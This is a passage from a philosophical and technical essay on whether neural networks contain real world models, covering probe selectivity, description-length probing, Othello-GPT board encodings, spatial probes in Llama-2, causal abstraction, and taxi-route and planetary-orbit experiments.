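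selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang found that, for parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than non-linear probes (small neural networks) and about as accurate. For the harder task of predicting grammatical links between words, the non-linear probes were more accurate, and they could be made more selective with little loss of accuracy.

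Control tasks sometimes give a very clear result. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) were almost perfect when trained on the real labels and 50% accurate when trained on shuffled ones. In other cases the result is misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on random tags. By this measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode the answers to a random task. A representation that identifies each word already contains the information needed to look up that word's random tag.

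Selectivity also measures the wrong ability for Goedecke's example. His mind-reader applies the rules of German, which don't help with random labels, so the mind-reader would do well on the real task and badly on the control task. The resulting high selectivity would suggest that Goedecke's brain recognises verbs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as evidence that the representation encodes the property. High selectivity is better evidence that the probe did not memorise the answers, since the probe may still have computed them itself.

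### Counting the cost of the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, charge for the probe as well as for its mistakes. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a network's activations, x₁ to xₙ, but only Alice knows the labels, y₁ to yₙ. Alice can send Bob a probe with weights θ, followed by whatever he needs to correct its predictions. The total length of her message in bits is

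L = L(θ) − Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

This is the same sum that statisticians use to choose between models, L(M) + L(D|M), with the probe as the model. A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to L(D|M), while a confident wrong one adds a lot. The mind-reader would have to send Bob enough German grammar to identify verbs from letters, and L(θ) would include the length of that grammar.

Sending every weight of a probe exactly would take more bits than necessary, so Voita and Titov use two more efficient codes. In the first, Alice sends each weight only as precisely as the predictions require. In the second, she sends only labels, starting with a small batch on which she and Bob both train the same probe. They use that probe to compress the next batch of labels, retrain it on everything sent so far, and repeat. If the activations have a simple relation to the labels, the probe learns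 it early and the later batches take few bits to send.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, an early language model. At its lowest layer, which encodes words without their context, a probe scored 93.7% on parts of speech and 96.3% on random tags. Judged by accuracy alone, the layer seemed to encode the random tags better. But the description length was 163,000 bits for the real tags and 267,000 for the random ones. When they varied the size and depth of the probe, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten versions, while the real tags had the shorter description length in all ten.

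Description length also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly, though not always. On the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, one of the two codes at the second layer was slightly shorter for the random network (54,300 bits) than for the trained one (56,800 bits).

Description length alone cannot settle whether the pattern is in the network or in the decoder, because a short program may take a very long time to run. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that, assuming exact arithmetic, almost all untrained transformers give different activations for different inputs. If this holds for a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights, a program could decode the board perfectly from its activations. It would run one list of moves after another through the network until the activations matched, and then apply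 the rules of Othello. The program would need the network's weights, but a short random-number program could generate them. The total description would therefore be very short, even though the network had calculated nothing about the board.

Voita and Titov avoid this problem because their probes are all small neural networks, which cannot carry out such a search. Using description length to locate a pattern therefore requires limiting how much calculation the decoder may do. Ladyman and Ross appeal to logical depth, the number of steps a program takes, for a similar purpose.

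### The Othello board in two vocabularies

Garg's October 2026 re-analysis compares probes with a baseline that uses only the moves. He tested Li and colleagues' network on 1,000 new random games and trained probes on positions from them. A linear probe classified 74.5% of squares correctly when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", and 98.6% when they were "mine", "yours" and "empty".

His strongest baseline knows who placed each disc and when, but never flips one. It is about 80% accurate for black and white and 81% for mine and yours. Garg measures how far a probe improves on the baseline with

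U = (probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy),

since a perfect decoder of the moves would have an accuracy of 1. For mine and yours, the linear probe recovers 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfection. For black and white, U is −30%, so the probe does worse than someone who ignores flips. A non-linear probe for black and white is 89.2% accurate and recovers 45%.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Against a baseline that uses only the move number and the position of the square, the linear probe for black and white seems to recover 33% of the gap. The strongest baseline uses a more powerful decoder than a linear probe, so Garg also tried a linear version, and the probe for black and white still fell slightly short of it. Adding the network's activations to the information about who placed each disc did not improve the linear prediction of black and white,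 but it improved the prediction of mine and yours by 18 percentage points.

The difference arises because a disc's colour is the product of two variables, and a linear probe can only add them with fixed weights. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let b be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then m × b, where 1 means black and −1 means white, and no weighted sum of m and b equals this product. If the probe counts "mine" as evidence for black, it will be right on Black's turns and wrong on White's. It can still identify the empty squares, and doing so while guessing the colours would again give about 73%, close to the 74.5% that Garg found.

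We can also compare the two vocabularies in bits. Each square has three possible states, so without any help a board takes 64 × log₂ 3, or about 101 bits. If a probe is wrong about a fraction e of the squares and the errors are evenly spread, correcting it takes

64 × [H(e) + e] bits,

where H is the binary entropy used earlier for the dots. The term H(e) covers the location of the errors, and each error needs one more bit to choose between the two remaining states.

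| Description of the board | Accuracy | Bits to correct one board |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 101 |
| Black/white, linear probe | 74.5% | 69 |
| Black/white, baseline without flips | 80% | 59 |
| Black/white, non-linear probe | 89.2% | 39 |
| Mine/yours, baseline without flips | 81% | 57 |
| Mine/yours, linear probe | 98.6% | 8 |

These figures leave out the bits needed to send the probe itself. Both linear probes have 98,304 weights, so each needs about the same number of bits, and the comparison between them is unaffected. Even at one bit per weight, the mine/yours probe would save bits overall only after about 1,050 boards, and the black/white probe only after about 3,000. This is no objection to either probe, since Alice has to send it only once and the network can process any number of games.

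The assumption that errors are evenly spread is cruder. Nearly all of them probably concern discs rather than empty squares. If so, a better code would take about 34 bits for "black" and "white" and 6 for "mine" and "yours", and the gap between the vocabularies would shrink from 61 bits to 28. As with the dots, an inefficient code can make a pattern look worse than it is.

The gap reflects how much calculation the decoder has to do, not how much information the network has about black and white. Someone who has decoded "mine" and "yours" needs at most one more bit, for whose turn it is, to work out the colour of every disc. The colours would then take 9 bits per board instead of 69.

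### A native vocabulary or a good choice

Othello-GPT itself may use "mine" and "yours". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a general view that supports this in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behavior, which researchers can extract. They call a proposed explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so predicting the same outputs is not enough. They compare the features inside a network to subatomic particles, which scientists can posit and discover without seeing them directly.

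There is good reason to treat information that a linear probe can read as special, because the next layer of the network also begins by taking weighted sums of the activations and can use that information without any preliminary calculation. This follows from the network's design rather than from researchers' convenience. The rules of Othello give another reason. A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs, whatever their colour, so a network that stored discs as black or white would have to combine each disc's colour with whose turn it was before it could apply the rule.

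This argument supports the change from colour to ownership better than it supports the division into squares. A linear probe that can read the values for A1 and B2 can also read A1 + B2 and A1 − B2, so one could replace the original values with these across the board and a probe would recover them about equally well. Researchers decode individual squares because the game has squares. Evidence that the network also treats them separately has to come from edits, and Baldwin's edit to A1 also changed B2, which suggests that the separation is imperfect. So the network seems to represent the board relative to the player, but its basic units may not be exactly the ones that people use.

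Yuan and Søgaard tried to avoid choosing a vocabulary. They object that probes can pick up spurious correlations and reveal nothing about how a network arranges information overall. They trained seven language models on Othello moves: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, fewer than 0.1% of each model's top predictions were illegal. Pretraining on ordinary language did not help much and sometimes did harm. On the championship games, GPT-2's error rate was 13.6% with pretraining on English and 5.6% without it.

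They then looked for a linear map W that turns one model's activations F₁ into another's, F₂, by minimizing ‖WF₁ − F₂‖. In one version they paired activations from the same point in the same game. In another they used no pairs and matched the two sets of activations by their overall shape. They report a high similarity between models and up to 99% accuracy in the version without pairs, and consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

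The replication makes it unlikely that the result depends on one small network. The comparison between models is less conclusive because it uses their final layers, which have to encode the predicted moves. All seven models learned to predict the same moves from the same games, so their final layers would probably resemble one another even if the models had reached their predictions in different ways. Comparing middle layers, where Baldwin's edits to the board worked best, would be more informative.

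### Places in language models

No short list of rules connects a city's name to its location, so it is harder to tell how much of the answer a decoder has computed itself. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected the names of about 40,000 places around the world, 30,000 in the United States, and 20,000 in New York City. They gave each name to Llama-2, recorded the activations at its last token, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for dates, using historical figures, works of entertainment, and news headlines.

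For the largest model, the probe's R² on new places (the share of the variation in the coordinates that it predicts) was 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York. Non-linear probes did little better and sometimes worse. Putting a request for the latitude and longitude before the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens there made the fit noticeably worse.

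In the earlier paper *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard compared their probes with control probes trained on shuffled coordinates. They scored each probe as 1 − (probe error / control error), so a perfect probe scores 1 and one that does no better than the control scores 0. According to Gurnee and Tegmark, the paper concluded that language models learn only limited geographic information, but its largest model was about 200 times smaller than the largest Llama-2.

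Gurnee and Tegmark raise a version of the German problem themselves. Suppose the model encodes only which country each place is in. A probe could learn each country's latitude from its training examples and output it whenever that country's feature was active. It would put every French town in the middle of France, and R² would be high even though the map would be in the probe and not in the model.

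To test this, they left all the places in one country out of the probe's training data, then used the probe to predict where those places were. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. A random guess would score 0.5.

| Region left out | Error when the probe has trained on other places in the region | Error when it has not |
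|---|---|---|
| A country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| A US state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| A borough of New York City | 0.262 | 0.433 |

These results are for the largest model. The probe usually placed the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into human coordinates. They also point out that the model might encode membership in regions larger or smaller than countries. If they are right about the conversion, the relative arrangement of places is in the network, while the latitude and longitude are partly in the probe.

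Garg trained decoders to predict a place's location using only short strings of letters from its name, which can indicate a language and so a region. Some names also included a state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". These decoders reached an R² of 0.61 for the world, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York. The probe on the largest Llama-2 explained 77% of the variance that spelling left unexplained for the world and 75% for the United States, but only 4% for New York. On the smallest Llama-2, the New York probe did worse than the spelling decoder. So the evidence for a map is good at the scale of the world but weak within New York, where boroughs and street numbers in the names could explain most of the result.

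The same method gives mixed results for other published probes. One set of probes predicted users' age, gender, education and social class from a chatbot's activations with 94–98% accuracy, but a decoder that saw only the wording of the conversations reached 92–98%. Role-playing models had written these conversations to reveal such attributes. Probes for truth did much better. Some that were trained on comparisons between numbers were 97% accurate on translations from Spanish to English, while a wording-only decoder was at chance.

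None of this shows that Llama-2 uses the locations. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe, and found some whose activity tracked location or date. They set these neurons to zero one at a time and looked for the contexts in which the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, many of these were sentences that should have ended with "Europe", such as one describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. For another, they were mostly descriptions of climate. Fixing a date neuron at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, book or film appeared. The paper compares this effect with that of nine other neurons from the same layer.

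They call the existence of these neurons very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features. For dates this is reasonable, since changing the neuron changed the predicted decade. For places the evidence is weaker, because a neuron that responded to European names but carried no information about distance would also matter for predicting the word "Europe". An experiment more like the Othello edits would move a city's encoding from one place to another and check whether the model's answers about distances, neighbouring countries and time zones changed.

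A map recovered from text may also be weak evidence of what the encoding is about. Louwerse and Benesh, in an earlier study that Gurnee and Tegmark cite, found that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth, a fictional world. Decoding a map shows that a text, or a network trained on it, preserves spatial relations, whether the places are real or invented.

### When any network fits any algorithm

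Goedecke trusts a pattern only if we can strengthen or weaken it and see the effect on the model's behavior. Sutter and colleagues argue that a powerful enough decoder can undermine this kind of evidence too.

They examine causal abstraction, the method Millière recommends for grammar, which tests a proposed algorithm by swapping activations between inputs. An alignment map φ translates a layer's activations h into the algorithm's variables. The researcher makes the swap in φ(h) and uses φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations. The score is the share of swaps that have the predicted effect. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

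Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit, any network fits any algorithm for the same task, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The layers of the network can be matched to the order of steps in the algorithm.
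- The network solves the task.

The reasoning behind the result resembles the mind-reader case. Each input produces distinct activations, so a map of unlimited complexity can identify the input and assign it whatever values the algorithm would. Every layer also has activations that lead to each possible output, so the map can turn each edited state into activations that produce the required answer. The map therefore performs all the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

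Their experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a language model reads that two friends, Juana and Kristi, found a mango, and it should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, the score was 100% on models with random weights. It was also high on small trained models that could not do the task, a case the theorem does not cover. With linear maps, the score came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and during training it roughly followed the model's performance on the task.

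Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss anything a network encodes in another way, but if they allow every map, a successful map is uninformative. They advise deciding case by case, and admit that they cannot formally justify why the linear results seem more trustworthy.

One reply comes from their own paper, where they trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and it failed on sentences with other names. A map that captured how the network works should also apply to new names. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and they describe that map as an extreme form of overfitting. This reply is probably the most useful because it does not assume that networks encode everything linearly. But their maps succeeded on new sentences with familiar names, even in random networks, so the test inputs have to differ from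 the training inputs in the right way.

Another reply is to restrict the maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the choice of maps to which operations on a network should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. It reports that researchers had found no non-linearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such encodings. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires linear maps that cannot enlarge any vector. This would prevent a map from amplifying a weak signal until it looked like an important variable.

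Linearity alone is not a sufficient safeguard, because some linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for (*Parasite Features*, 2026). In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps that could only rotate the activations were less prone to this error but missed real variables in harder tasks. The trade-off that Sutter and colleagues describe therefore also exists among linear maps.

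*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even perfect agreement between a network and an algorithm under every corresponding intervention does not show where in the network each variable is. Showing that also requires assigning each variable its own separate part of the network. An Othello network could therefore respond to edits exactly as if it had a variable for square E6, even if it had no separate part for that square.

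Sutter and colleagues' argument applies less strongly to the Othello edits than to other uses of causal abstraction, because Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues trained their probes only to read the board. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the swaps produce the right outputs, so the maps could learn to exploit any route to those outputs. The Othello probes had no information about how an edit would change the predicted moves, so they could not have learned to produce the right ones. The probes were also trained only on boards that legal play can reach, yet Li and colleagues' edits worked just as well on unreachable boards.

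## How much error and rivalry a real pattern can bear

The Othello edits are good evidence that the encoded board is in the network and not just an artifact of the probe. They don't show how the network works out the board from the moves, or how it gets from the board to a prediction. In 2024 a group of student researchers studied both steps and concluded that Othello-GPT applies many independent rules, each about a small part of the board. This seems to conflict with the claim that the network keeps track of the board.

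### A board or a bag of rules

Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, gives two examples of these rules. When the latest move is A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". This is often right, because a disc played on A4 often traps the discs beside it, but it is wrong if the move trapped discs only along another line. Another neuron marks B4 as empty if B4 does not come before A4 in the list of moves, which is wrong whenever someone plays B4 later. Many rules like these overlap, and some contradict each other, but together they nearly always give the right board.

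Mitchell was unimpressed by the first Othello results. She changed her mind after Nanda and colleagues found the linear encoding, which she and some collaborators tried and failed to discredit. She accepts that the encoding is causal and relevant to the network's task, but she also expects a world model to be abstract and easy to use. If the students are right, she thinks Othello-GPT's model is more like Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the positions of the planets. Its predictions are mostly accurate, but it would be hard to adapt to a ten-by-ten board.

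The students found their rules largely by hand. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search with decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions. For each neuron, they fitted a tree that predicts its activation from whether each square is "mine", "yours" or empty, which square a player has just used, and which discs have just flipped. There are 320 possible questions, and each path through a tree contains at most four. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%.

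These trees are real patterns by Dennett's criterion. Describing a full tree takes about 253 bits. Its fifteen questions, each chosen from 320, take about 125 bits, and its sixteen possible answers take 128 at eight bits each. If activations were normally distributed, explaining a share R² of their variation would save ½ log₂(1/(1 − R²)) bits per activation, or 0.87 bits when R² is 0.7. The total saving would then exceed the length of the tree's description after about 290 positions, or five games.

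Singh and colleagues also tested whether the rules matter to the network's predictions. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced the well-explained neurons in whole layers with the trees' outputs, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed those neurons.

A finer test used two patterns for each square, such as a diagonal line and a row, either of which can make a move there legal. Singh and colleagues silenced the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of the first group and 1.5% of the second. Without the squares around the centre, the figures were 7.7% and 0.76%. The effect is therefore quite specific to the pattern, but far from complete. Even away from the centre, the move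 kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the first group. They infer that the network has other ways of predicting these moves, and also cite work on "flip" circuits that update the ownership of discs and do not follow local rules.

The two descriptions are compatible for the later layers. The trees split on whether discs are "mine" or "yours", so their rules are about the board. The trees worked about as well when Singh and colleagues gave them the board decoded from the network's own activations. A neuron can hardly respond to whether a diagonal makes H3 legal unless earlier layers have supplied information about the discs on that diagonal.

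A long list of local checks does not rule out a short general rule either. The rule that every move must trap a disc becomes 960 separate patterns when written out for every square, direction and length of run. An ordinary Othello program also checks lines one at a time, but nobody would say it lacks the general rule. The program can reuse the same short piece of code for every square. A transformer has to do most of its checking in parallel, so one would expect many neurons to each check a particular place.

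The descriptions compete if the local rules are not just instances of the general one. The rule about A4, B4 and C4 is a shortcut that is usually right, and no list of the 960 patterns would include it. A network made of such shortcuts should make errors where several of them fail together, and should be poor at patterns absent from its training data. Researchers could test this by removing every capture along one diagonal from the training games, then checking whether the network handles that diagonal as it handles the others. Li and colleagues ran a different test when they removed an opening, because almost every local pattern still occurs in games with other openings. Mitchell's ten-by-ten board is a less fair test because Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares, so it would fail however general its rules were.

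### The street map of Manhattan

A network can also predict legal moves without keeping track of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

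They therefore look at longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same state, a network with a coherent world model should allow the same continuations after both. They call this compression, though Dennett uses the word differently. If two sequences lead to different states, some continuation will be legal after one and illegal after the other, and the network should make the same distinction. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct distinctions that it makes.

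Their main example uses taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence gives a starting point, a destination and the direction to take at every intersection. They trained one network on shortest routes, one on the shortest routes under simulated traffic, and one on random walks through the 4,580 intersections. All three nearly always chose a legal next turn. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. Linear probes recovered the current intersection from the networks with 91% to 99% accuracy.

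They then simulated detours by replacing some of each network's turns with random legal ones. They also ran the same tests on Li and colleagues' two Othello networks.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | Valid routes or games with 1% detours | With 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest routes in traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 52% | 3% |
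| Random walks in Manhattan | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 99% | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.27 | 66% | 5% |
| Random Othello games | 0.98 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

The Othello network trained on random games passes easily, and most of the evidence for an encoded board comes from networks of that kind. The network trained on championship games fails, although the older tests had shown little difference between the two. Random data probably helps because it includes unusual positions and roundabout routes, where habits learned from sensible play or driving would give the wrong answer.

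The compression test is strict. For each pair of sequences, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the network and counted the pair as a complete failure if even one direction was allowed after one sequence but not the other. If a continuation has about 50 directions, each pair involves 1,500 checks, and a network that made a random error once in about 2,200 checks would fail half the time. A network with an almost perfect map could therefore have produced the score of 0.50 for random walks.

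However, the errors do not seem to be random. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map that each network's routes implied, adding a false street only when a route required one. For the network trained on random walks, the map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over other streets. As a control, they randomly corrupted routes from the real map at the network's own error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to Manhattan. The network's mistakes thus have some structure, or at least differ from random errors added to correct routes.

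### Kepler and Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examine what a network learns when it is trained a little further on a new task. A network that has learned Newton's mechanics from the movements of planets should need only a few examples to learn about forces. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on 1% of the true forces on the planets, and it predicted the rest poorly.

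In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's predicted forces. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

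Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that it has no law of force. When predictions are poor, a search through many formulas will find one that happens to fit the errors. Because the errors differ between samples, the search would find a different formula each time, and all five formulas would describe noise.

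They also applied the method to Othello. They assigned 0 or 1 at random to each board, trained the networks further on a few examples, and checked whether lists of moves that lead to the same board received the same answer. A transformer trained on Othello gave matching answers for 70% of pairs with the same board, and different answers for 62% of pairs with different boards. An untrained transformer scored 71% and 84%, so learning Othello had not helped. When they trained networks to output the whole board, many of the incorrect boards still had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. They suggest that a network often recovers only "enough of" the board to work out what is legal.

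This result seems to conflict with the earlier success of the random-game network, but the two tests probably measure different things. Linear probes recover nearly every square from Othello-GPT's middle layers, so those layers contain more information than the legal moves require. Further training, however, changes the weights, and it may begin with whatever is easiest to use near the output, where the network has already turned the board into a list of moves. The result counts against the board being the network's basis for learning anything new about Othello, but it does not show that the network has no representation of the board.

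Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the failure with planets came from the experimental setup. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered a bin's position from its vector with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. The network's representation of distance was too poor for it to work out a force that depends on distance.

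Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as continuous numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The networks predicted well, but what probes could recover from them depended on how many past positions they were given. With the last 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian, because Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian.

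The reply shows that the original failure was not inevitable, but the evidence for a Newtonian network is weaker than those figures suggest. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's acceleration is roughly

[r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / Δt²,

where r(t) is now its position at time t. This is a weighted sum of three positions. Any layer that holds the last two positions and a good prediction of the next one therefore also holds the force, in a form that a linear probe can read, whether or not the network calculated the prediction from the force. Liu and colleagues used probes but no edits, so they cannot tell these cases apart. They also chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs two. And the Keplerian network was the better predictor over long stretches, so nothing in the task itself favoured Newton.

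### One list of moves and two boards

In the Othello experiments so far, a list of moves determines the position on the board. Chawla and colleagues changed this by training each network on two games that use the same squares but have different rules. In a variant they call NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour. Suppose White traps black discs on C4, D4 and E4. In ordinary Othello all three turn white, but in NoMidFlip the disc on D4 stays black. Many lists of moves are legal in both games, so someone who sees only such a list cannot tell which colour the disc on D4 is.

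The best prediction then has to draw on both boards. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of legal moves in the two games, a move that is legal in both should get the probability

P(game 1 | moves) / n₁ + P(game 2 | moves) / n₂,

and a move that is legal in only one game should get only that game's term.

The mixed networks came close to this ideal. A probe trained on one game worked almost as well for editing the other game's board as that game's own probe. The more often the two games disagreed about a square, the more its encodings differed, and in the last layer the frequency of disagreement explained 95% of the variation. The networks therefore seem to use one shared encoding, rather than keeping two boards in separate parts of their activations, and to adjust it where the games are likely to conflict.

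Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between Othello and NoMidFlip to a few components in the fourth and fifth layers. They used lists of moves that were still legal in both games and looked at the possible next moves that were legal in only one. Without any edit, 48% of the probability on those next moves went to the ones legal in Othello. Editing the components towards NoMidFlip reduced this share to 1%, and editing them towards Othello raised it to 68%. Removing the components lowered the total probability on legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but it raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%.

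A second variant, DelFlank, gave a different result. In this game, players remove trapped discs and can move next to any of their own, so games soon diverge from Othello. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 were still legal in Othello after five moves, and only about 19 after ten. A longer list of moves that is legal in both games is therefore almost certainly from Othello. On such lists, probes at the fifth layer recovered the Othello board with 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. An edit at the second layer that pushed the network towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank figure to 77%, but the same kind of edit at the fifth layer, where the network's representation was largely fixed on one board, had almost no effect on its moves.

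### Moves that break the rules

A world model should also capture how one state can lead to another. Cao and colleagues studied this by giving Othello-GPT games with three kinds of illegal move: a disc on an occupied square, a disc that traps nothing, and a move that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes could separate all three from legal moves and from one another.

They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. If z_t is the network's vector after move t, the length of the step it has just taken is

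d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖.

They compare each step with the average for that stage of a legal game, then the four steps from move t onwards with the four before it. The score is high when the steps become unusually short. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The detector did better on discs that trap nothing (76%) than on discs placed on occupied squares (60%). Applying it to the output of a sparse autoencoder raised the overall figure to about 75%.

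The training games contained no illegal moves, so the network's response to them is a by-product of learning legal play. This is some evidence that the network encodes how positions change as well as the positions themselves. But the scores for legal and illegal moves overlap heavily, and Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work. An unusual legal move might also shorten the steps.

Illegal moves raise a difficulty for the realist too. The rules still determine which moves are legal on the boards that no game can reach, so the network's predictions there can be right or wrong. But the rules do not define the board that results from placing a disc on an occupied square. A probe will still decode some board, and there is no correct board to compare it with.

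### Distorted maps

Dennett describes each of his frames of dots as "a window on an indefinitely larger world of further data". The taxi networks show why it matters how much of that data we look at. When Vafa and colleagues chose starting points and destinations at random, between 20% and 35% of the networks' routes were invalid. If a route has about 50 directions and one mistake makes it invalid, the networks got fewer than 1% of directions wrong. Frame D, the clearest of Dennett's frames, has 1% noise. In the routes these networks normally produce, the street map of Manhattan is therefore a real pattern with very little noise.

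Adding random detours tests the pattern on a wider range of routes. For the network trained on shortest routes, the pattern almost disappeared when 10% of the turns were detours. For the network trained on random walks, 97% of routes were valid even when half the turns were detours. No one could have predicted this difference from a low error rate on familiar data. We therefore need to ask how far the description continues to hold, which is close to what Ladyman and Ross meant by requiring real patterns to be projectible.

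Dennett also allows us, for some purposes, to describe a frame as "bar code with 25% noise" without saying which dots are wrong. This treats all sets of errors of the same size as equivalent. The control with corrupted routes shows that for a taxi network they are not equivalent, since the same number of random errors would imply a much better map. "Manhattan with 1% noise" is a fair summary of what the network does under ordinary conditions, but it leaves out what someone planning a street closure would most want to know. Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, uses Dennett's analogy to argue that reports of belief describe what someone believes without specifying its content, because no description can capture all of its "noisiness". The same seems true of the claim that a network has a map.

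### Which disagreements can be settled

Two descriptions of a network may both predict its behaviour well and still differ on particular cases, as Jones's and Brown's descriptions of Ella did. In many of the examples above, more tests would show which description is better. "It has a map and makes occasional slips" and "it has learned habits for common routes" give the same predictions for ordinary trips but different ones for detours, and the detour results favour the second description for the network trained on shortest routes. Nudging a simulated planet partway through its orbit could similarly distinguish Liu and colleagues' two networks. A network that uses only local forces should continue correctly from the new position and velocity, while one that fits an ellipse to all the earlier points should make errors because some of those points belong to the old orbit.

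Sometimes two descriptions differ only as Fahrenheit and Celsius do, so there is no disagreement to settle. The array of 1s and −1s and the board of "mine" and "yours" are an example.

Dennett's stable indeterminacy is a third possibility, and it requires more than disagreement. Suppose two short descriptions of a network are each wrong in 10% of cases. Both are wrong in 4% of cases, and they disagree in another 12%, where each is right half the time. Running the network on those cases shows which description was right each time, but defenders of each description can still treat its failures as noise. The indeterminacy is stable only if no simple condition predicts which description will be right when they disagree. If there is such a condition, a combined description will be wrong in only 4% of cases and will save H(0.10) − H(0.04), or about 0.23 bits, per case. A condition that takes 1,000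 bits to state would save more bits than that after about 4,400 cases.

Nobody can collect enough comparable cases for a person like Ella or rerun her life, but researchers can generate millions of cases from a trained network, repeat any of them exactly, and invent situations that would never come up. Stable indeterminacy should therefore be much rarer in networks, at least about what they will do. It can survive where the disagreements have no pattern short enough to find or use. The weights predict every case, but they are much too long to compete with either short description.

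A realist will say that this concedes too much, because looking inside the network removes the indeterminacy altogether. There is good support for this. In the network trained on Othello and DelFlank, the moves fit both games, but probes show that the network encodes one board far better than the other. Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer and four-layer networks are a similar case. An observer limited to behavior might have wrongly called either case indeterminate.

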